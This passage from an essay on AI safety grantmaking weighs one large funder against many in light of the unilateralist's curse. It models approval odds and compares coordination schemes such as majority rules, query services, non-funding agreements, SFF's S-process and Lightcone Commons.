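New donors could recreate the problem on a larger scale. TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly come from shares in those companies, so a fall in the shares' value would shrink the budget for scrutiny. A dozen foundations that all held Anthropic shares would lose money at the same time. Good Ventures' founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, are less exposed. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued their Anthropic stake at about $500 million in November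 2025, compared with a fortune and foundation worth about $21 billion. The stake has presumably grown a good deal since. They have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### A handful of funders

The adviser calls the unilateralist's curse a "real and serious" objection, particularly in AI safety. He answers that the realistic choice is between one large funder and a handful. Even if each Anthropic co-founder started a foundation and several existing funds grew, he expects fewer than fifteen organisations comparable in size to Coefficient, since there isn't enough money for a hundred.

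The curse model, with independent errors, gives these chances that somebody approves a harmful project.

| True value | 1 funder | 2 funders | 15 funders | 100 funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 92.5% | nearly 100% |
| V = −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 29.2% | 90.0% |
| V = −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.6% |

Fifteen funders are much safer than a hundred when projects are very harmful, but only slightly safer when projects are mildly harmful. Two funders carry only about twice the risk of one. These results therefore support the adviser's original comparison, between one Coefficient and two, much better than his upper limit of fifteen. With the invented approval rates used earlier, a second funder was worth adding unless the harm from a bad project was more than 24 times the benefit from a good one.

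He also says that none of the remedies in the original paper on the curse puts a single decision-maker in charge. That isn't quite right, because the tallest-person rule does, though Bostrom and colleagues prefer other remedies.

He also concedes that new foundations would have to compete for scarce grantmakers, might share current funders' views and would make worse grants at first. For these reasons he mostly recommends expanding existing funds, and he doesn't want Coefficient to shrink.

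He declares a conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his argument for it. He advises donors and also manages a global health fund, which gives about $3 million a year and which he thinks could do far more with $50 million to $100 million. Donors who followed his advice to spread their money might well become his clients. His grantmaking experience is also mostly in global health, where a harmful grant is less likely to endanger people far beyond the project.

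### Whether a lone funder can be talked down

The adviser's sharpest claim, that a lone funder is the one actor that "can never be talked down", is false if taken literally. Coefficient's grantmakers consult experts and colleagues, and a second person has to approve each grant. One grantmaker says that even the staff who work on AI often disagree about which grants are good enough. Good Ventures can also reject Coefficient's recommendations.

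But a funder chooses its own advisers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy consulted AI labs and safety organisations before making the OpenAI grant, and relied largely on its technical advisers for the view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant page. It doesn't prove that anyone gave bad advice, but it means some of the people best placed to object had reasons not to.

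Outside experts who hope for a grant themselves may have a different reason to stay quiet. Staff can object more freely, but Coefficient doesn't decide by majority vote, so a grant can go ahead even if most of the team would have refused it.

Another large funder wouldn't need Coefficient's money, so it could say what it thought. But like an adviser, it couldn't block a grant.

### The projects Coefficient wants others to fund

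In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient said that Good Ventures declines some opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as certain conservative policy groups. Other projects do better with a different donor. A group working on European policy gains credibility from recognisably European funders, and an organisation that caps Good Ventures' share at half its budget can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere.

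For these reasons, and because the field needs more money, Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants (those that only just seem worth making). At a ratio of three, $10 million from a new donor would do as much good as another $30 million from Good Ventures.

A ratio above one is evidence of errors of omission. If a single pool of money could pay for anything, its managers would move money from the weakest grants to better projects until the two were about equally good. Because the gap remains, the field is leaving some projects unfunded or underfunded while paying for others that Coefficient considers less than half as valuable.

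The ratio is Coefficient's own estimate, published in an appeal to donors in October 2025, before the large increase in funding. Part of the gap isn't a mistake by anyone, since a grant that is valuable because it comes from a European donor would be worth less if Good Ventures made it. Coefficient's staff had also already found these projects and judged them good, so the problem in those cases was a shortage of willing donors rather than bad judgement by the central grantmaker.

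A new donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations can therefore fix some of these omissions without adding another independent judge, which worsens the unilateralist's curse only slightly. This kind of giving is increasing. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total directed across all its causes at just over $1 billion, so other donors supplied about a fifth. But such donors can't correct Coefficient's blind spots unless they also look for projects it has missed or rejected. Many do use their own judgement. In late 2024, the Coefficient grantmaker who described the search for conservative policy groups said the other donors his organisation advised turned down most of its recommendations.

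## How several funders can share the safeguards of one

Two foundations can keep separate bank accounts and still decide together which projects are too dangerous to fund. One donor can also divide money among dozens of people who each decide alone, as Jaan Tallinn does through SFF's 40 or so speculators and their quick grants. If all 40 judged every application independently, at least one of them would approve a fairly harmful project (V = −2) 60% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a single judge. Pooling money therefore doesn't protect funders from the unilateralist's curse unless they also pool their judgement.

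### Majority approval

Suppose five judges each approve 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, as in the earlier example, and that a project needs approval from three of them.

| Who decides | Good projects backed | Bad projects backed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 68% | 0.9% |
| Majority of five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 62% | 5.5% |
| Majority of five, perfectly correlated errors | 60% | 10% |

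If the judges' errors are independent, the majority backs more good projects and fewer bad ones than one judge would. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority backs hardly any more good projects, but it still avoids almost half of the bad ones.

The vote also takes time. One judge needs 1,000 readings to assess 1,000 proposals, while five judges need 5,000, or about 4,000 if they stop as soon as three of them agree.

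Requiring majority approval hurts unusual work most. If only one judge in five would recognise a project's value, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent funders will back it, but only a 6% chance that a majority will. Wolfram Institute's *How Democratic Coarse-Graining Filters Against Some of the Research That Matters Most* gives the example of Katalin Karikó, who failed to win grants for her mRNA work for over a decade and later received a Nobel Prize for it. Her case also illustrates the risk of correlated errors, since a second or third chance didn't help her while reviewers shared the same doubts about RNA.

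Three approvals out of five isn't always the right number to require. Sah and Stiglitz derived a rule for choosing it, which is easiest to follow using odds. In the example, 900 proposals are good and 100 are bad, so the initial odds that a proposal is good are 9 to 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A project is worth funding if the odds exceed H, the harm from a bad project divided by the benefit from a good one.

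| Approvals out of five | Odds that the project is good | Worth funding if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 28 to 1 | 28 |
| 3 | 384 to 1 | 384 |
| 4 | 5,184 to 1 | 5,184 |
| 5 | about 70,000 to 1 | about 70,000 |

Funders who share their verdicts could therefore require two approvals for ordinary work and four or five for hazardous work. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow more slowly than the committee.

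### Asking other funders

The simplest arrangement is for a funder to call another funder before making a grant. The second funder shares whatever it is willing to say, but only the first can stop the grant. This fails when nobody calls, as happened when donors funded projects because they assumed LTFF would fund them, although LTFF had already rejected them.

In *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023), KatSpartz, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz announced the Nonlinear Network, which would show a single application to many funders at once. Donors had told Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, that they wanted to fund good projects but didn't know where to find them. Applicants could reuse an application they had written for another funder, even while waiting for that funder's answer. The network soon grew to about 50 funders.

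This led to an argument on Facebook, which a participant later published as *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, warned that if people apply to enough funders, somebody will eventually fund a harmful project. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though far from all, seemed harmful, not just poor value.

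Kat Woods of Nonlinear replied that these donors were already giving money away, with the same risk, and would now have better projects to choose from. Nonlinear also planned channels where funders could discuss applicants, so that a donor could see whether many others thought a project harmful. But she wrote that if you asked 100 informed people who shared the movement's values, you would rarely find more than half calling a project harmful on balance. Zabel and Woods could both be right if most grantmakers think some proposals are harmful but disagree about which ones.

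The organiser from the research training programme MATS proposed a query service instead. A trusted third party would know about every proposal that participating funders had rejected. A funder considering an applicant could ask the third party, which would put that funder in touch with any who had said no, so nobody would need to circulate rejected projects to everyone else.

An open database shows every rejected project to the boldest funder in the network. The query service avoids this, but it mostly helps funders who are careful enough to ask. Suppose four of five funders ask and learn enough to avoid every bad project, while the fifth never asks. If the fifth judges as well as the others, the share of bad projects that get funded falls from 41% to 10%. If the fifth is lax and approves half of all bad projects, the share falls only from 67% to 50%.

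A funder would also learn less than they might expect from a record that lists refusals without reasons. In the example, a project that two funders have independently refused still has a 64% chance of being good. The funder needs to know why the others refused, but the others may not know whether the project is harmful. One participant in the debate pointed out that a grantmaker stops investigating once an application is clearly below the bar. It is also much easier to be confident that about a quarter of all applications are harmful than to be confident that a particular one is.

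Foresight Institute's *Nonlinear Network Information Session* describes the network's first round as successful and mentions plans for more rounds. Success at matching projects with donors doesn't answer Zabel's objection, which was about projects that donors should not have funded.

### Screens and agreements

In the forum debate about centralised grantmaking, one participant suggested that a central team could remove clearly bad projects and then let every funder choose freely among the rest. The funders would share this screening, which could stop a grant, but any mistake the team made would affect all of them.

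One version, proposed in the Facebook debate, doesn't need a permanent team. Three randomly chosen funders look at each application before it reaches the network. If all three think it is harmful, nobody else sees it. A 2–1 split might go to a second panel. In the curse model, at least one of 50 funders acting alone would almost certainly fund a V = −1 project. A unanimous panel of three would remove it 60% of the time. If two votes were enough, the panel would remove it 93% of the time, but it would also remove 7% of the projects that do as much good as this one does harm (V = +1).

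The same participant suggested that funders could rate projects anonymously as they read them, and that the network could remove a project once the ratings made it likely enough that a majority would oppose it. This takes less work than a panel, but the boldest funder might be among the first readers and pay before anyone has objected. A rule against paying until several funders had rated the project would prevent this, but it would also delay funding.

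Some funders already share an entire review process. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the Alignment Project with partners that include OpenAI, Microsoft and AISTOF, and together they have £27 million for alignment research. They received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants from the first round. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), a group of funders worried about nuclear war chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.44 million. In both cases the partners choose grants for a shared programme, but a partner that liked a rejected project could presumably still pay for it from its other money.

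Funders could close that gap by agreeing not to fund projects that most of them consider harmful. One forum commenter said such an agreement was part of the original design of the first EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors. Members would pool only their judgements about harm, and each could still fund projects that no other member found appealing.

This separates the question of whether a project is harmful from the question of whether to fund it, which a majority vote combines. A funder with limited money refuses many projects that it considers good, so a vote on whether to fund a project is much stricter than a vote on whether it is harmful. Suppose each of five funders wants to back a project only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, and calls the project harmful only if that estimate is below 0. The results below assume that the funders' errors are independent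 and normally distributed.

| Rule | Chance of funding a good project (V = +1) | Chance of funding a harmful project (V = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 50% | 2.3% |
| Any of five can fund it | 97% | 10.9% |
| Any of five can fund it, unless at least three call it harmful | 94% | 1.2% |
| At least three of five must want to fund it | 50% | 0.01% |

The agreement in the third row does better than a single funder on both counts, and it still funds nearly all the good projects that five independent funders would support. If the funders' errors were perfectly correlated, all four rules would give the single funder's results, so real funders' results fall somewhere in between.

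The agreement has practical weaknesses. Members have to spend time judging projects they don't intend to fund, and they have to report honestly. A member can also break the agreement. And if Woods is right that most people rarely call a project harmful, the agreement will block very few projects.

### How the S-process works

SFF's S-process (the "S" stands for simulation) is the most developed system in AI safety for combining several people's judgements. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka designed it.

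One speculator's support is usually enough to get an application into a round, because a speculation grant guarantees that the round will consider it. A recommender can also add an application directly, but this is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant.

The recommenders then read the applications and enter a marginal value function for each one, which describes how much good each additional dollar would do. The first $100,000 might be very valuable because it keeps a group running, while anything above $300,000 might be worth nothing. An algorithm cycles through the recommenders, giving out money on behalf of each according to the values that person entered (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders see the results, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their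 numbers over several meetings.

The donor enters similar functions for the recommenders, and these functions determine how much money each recommender directs. In 2025 the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom directed $14.0 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The donor can adjust the final amounts and, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, always has the final say. A round takes six to eight months.

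One recommender's enthusiasm can be enough to get a project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. If another recommender thinks a project is harmful and values it at zero, their share of the money goes elsewhere, but the enthusiastic recommender's share doesn't change.

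An objector can try to persuade the enthusiast or the donor. If that fails, the objector can publicly disendorse the grant, which marks it with an asterisk in the announcement. In 2025 Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 despite two disendorsements, and Zig Zag Technology one of $30,000 despite one. In 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Charter Cities Institute got $119,000 despite two disendorsements. The two disputed grants in 2025 were about 2% of the money recommended that year. That share probably understates the disagreement, because some objectors may prefer not to go public, and discussions may have ended the most disputed grants before the announcement.

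Since 2024, SFF has also included an artificial recommender that uses the average of everyone's value functions. Low scores count against a project in that average, but the artificial recommender accounted for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025.

Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method with more donors. As Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, a screening team reads and labels each application. Evaluators then list projects in the order they would fund them, and donors list the evaluators they trust, individual projects, or both. When several people want to fund the same project, the software divides the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. Donors can respond to each other's changes until the round closes.

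Nobody can block another donor's grant. Habryka can refuse to send a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but the donor can still pay the grantee directly. The platform bans donors who promise money and don't pay, but it doesn't penalize donors who ignore warnings.

Lightcone Commons does make warnings easier to find. Evaluators' funding orders are visible to all donors and evaluators by default, and Habryka encourages evaluators to share their reasons and debate them. Donors can see almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Lightcone Commons therefore shares information and costs, as SFF does, but one approval is still enough to fund a project, so it protects against harmful projects only when people change their minds after reading each other's objections.

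### Regrantors and what their hosts check

A regranting programme deliberately gives that power to more people. In the Facebook debate, the participant who later published it defended the FTX Future Fund's regrants against the complaint that LTFF would have funded the same projects anyway. He wrote that many grantees would never have thought of applying to LTFF, and that regrantors felt responsible for seeking them out. The MATS organiser was more worried about the programme. He thought the Future Fund had supported many small projects that attracted little attention, and that large numbers of low-quality projects could do harm even if none seemed important enough to criticise individually.

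What a host checks therefore matters most for small grants, because outsiders are unlikely to examine them. On Manifund, a project receives donors' pledges only if the applicant signs a grant agreement, the project reaches its minimum funding, and Manifund approves it, according to the page for Sinclair's *SOTA Public Research Database + Search Tool*. Otherwise the donors get their money back. Manifund can thus stop a grant that every donor likes. How much this helps depends on what Manifund looks for, since a check for fraud or legal problems will not catch a sincere applicant with a hazardous plan.

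Lightcone Commons lets each donor choose how closely to supervise the people who make immediate grants with that donor's money. The donor can review every grant personally, have the platform's staff go through a simple checklist, or let grants go out without any review.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies more on incentives. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes how speculators gain or lose budget depending on how the next round's recommenders value their grants. In its example, a speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant and has $150,000 left. The recommenders later value the grant at $33,000 on the round's scale. Tallinn has decided to pay three times that value, so the speculator's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000.

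This rewards speculators for finding projects that others will also value, so they have a reason to consider others' opinions before acting. But the published formula doesn't seem to include negative values. A harmful grant would then cost a speculator no more of their budget than a useless one.

The later evaluation also can't undo a grant. If the round's recommendation is smaller than what a speculator has already given, the grantee keeps the larger amount. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University had received $480,000 in speculation grants, and the round's recommendation was $32,000. The speculators valued the laboratory's work far more than the recommenders did, but that doesn't mean the work was harmful. SFF expects speculators to notify each other of their decisions. If they did so a few days before paying, the others would have a chance to object.

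### Refusing together

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause their own recombinant DNA research. A more recent case involves funders. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody try to make them unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe, and asked funders to make clear that they would not support research aimed at making them.

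The scientists asked each funder to make its own public commitment. Their article did not create a contract between funders, a shared list of applicants or a penalty for anyone who paid for the work anyway. The request covered only attempts to create mirror organisms, not other research on mirror-image molecules.

Such a refusal is easier to keep because it is narrow. A funder can usually tell whether a proposal aims to build a mirror bacterium, and the project would need years of expensive laboratory work, so a refusal could stop it. AI safety has few categories this clear. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about RLHF even in hindsight, and every funder would interpret a promise not to fund "research that accelerates capabilities" differently. Funders could more easily agree on something specific, such as refusing to pay for publishing a particular kind of dangerous method.

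### Confidentiality and blacklists

Grantmakers often refuse a project because of the applicant. One participant in the Facebook debate gave the example of a good idea from someone untrustworthy, or from someone who would carry it out so badly that nobody else could try it later. A grantmaker who shares such concerns in writing with 50 other funders should expect the applicant to see them eventually. The warning doesn't benefit the grantmaker and may turn the applicant against them.

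Funders' promises to applicants also limit what they can share. SFF tells applicants that it may pass their applications to other funders who might want to support them or assess their work afterwards, but that it will not otherwise share the materials or its evaluations without permission. This makes favorable judgments easier to share than unfavorable ones. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends to other donors projects that Tallinn's money didn't cover, but there is no equivalent list of projects that donors should avoid.

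Science funders face a similar choice. *A common grant application database would cut the waste of resubmission* (Spivakov, 2025) suggests keeping sound but rejected proposals where other funders can consider them. The Good Science Project's *America Already Built the World's Largest Science-Vetting Machine* proposes sharing the reviewers' scores and comments too, if the scientist agrees. The Federation of American Scientists also wants researchers to choose when and how to share their proposals, since some contain ideas that others could take.

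Requiring consent to share reviews protects applicants, but it weakens the system as a safeguard. Applicants will share encouraging reviews but not those from reviewers who thought the project dangerous. Funders may then start to treat not sharing as a bad sign, which puts pressure on everyone to share.

A shared record could also turn one funder's mistake into a blacklist. In the running example, one funder refuses 40% of good projects. If the other four copy its refusals, that 40% goes unfunded, whereas five funders judging separately would miss only 1% of good projects. To avoid this, each funder could record its own verdict before seeing the others'. Funders could also mark whether they judged a project "below our bar" or "probably harmful", and let applicants respond to a claim of harm when this would not expose a source.

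Some people suspect that warnings about harm are partly about power. Two participants in the Facebook debate said that others had used such warnings to concentrate decisions in a small group, and one of them added that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI. A query service run by the largest funder would do little to reassure these sceptics. They might trust one run by an organisation that makes no grants, especially if it published how many warnings it passed on and how many applicants disputed them.

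### Funders who never join

None of these arrangements restrains a funder who stays outside. Under the agreement on harmful projects, the chance that one of five members funds a V = −1 project is 1.2%. Adding one outsider with the same bar raises it to 3.4%, still much lower than the 12.9% for six funders acting independently. With ten outsiders it is 21.5%, compared with 29.2% for fifteen independent funders. So an agreement keeps most of its value if it includes most funders, but achieves little if it includes only a third.

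The chance rises to 17% if the one outsider is careless and funds anything it thinks is better than nothing. Commercial investors are outsiders too, and a profitable AI company is unlikely to need money from any funder that has signed such an agreement.

The funders who least want advice are probably the most likely to stay out of a shared arrangement, so it has to offer them something else. Lightcone Commons offers applications, other people's evaluations and a way to share costs, and it asks little of donors beyond confidentiality and the intention to give at least about $50,000. A network like this could require members to say when they think a project is harmful and to read such warnings before they pay. A stricter rule that let a majority block a grant would protect better against harmful projects, but the boldest donors might then leave and fund the same projects alone.
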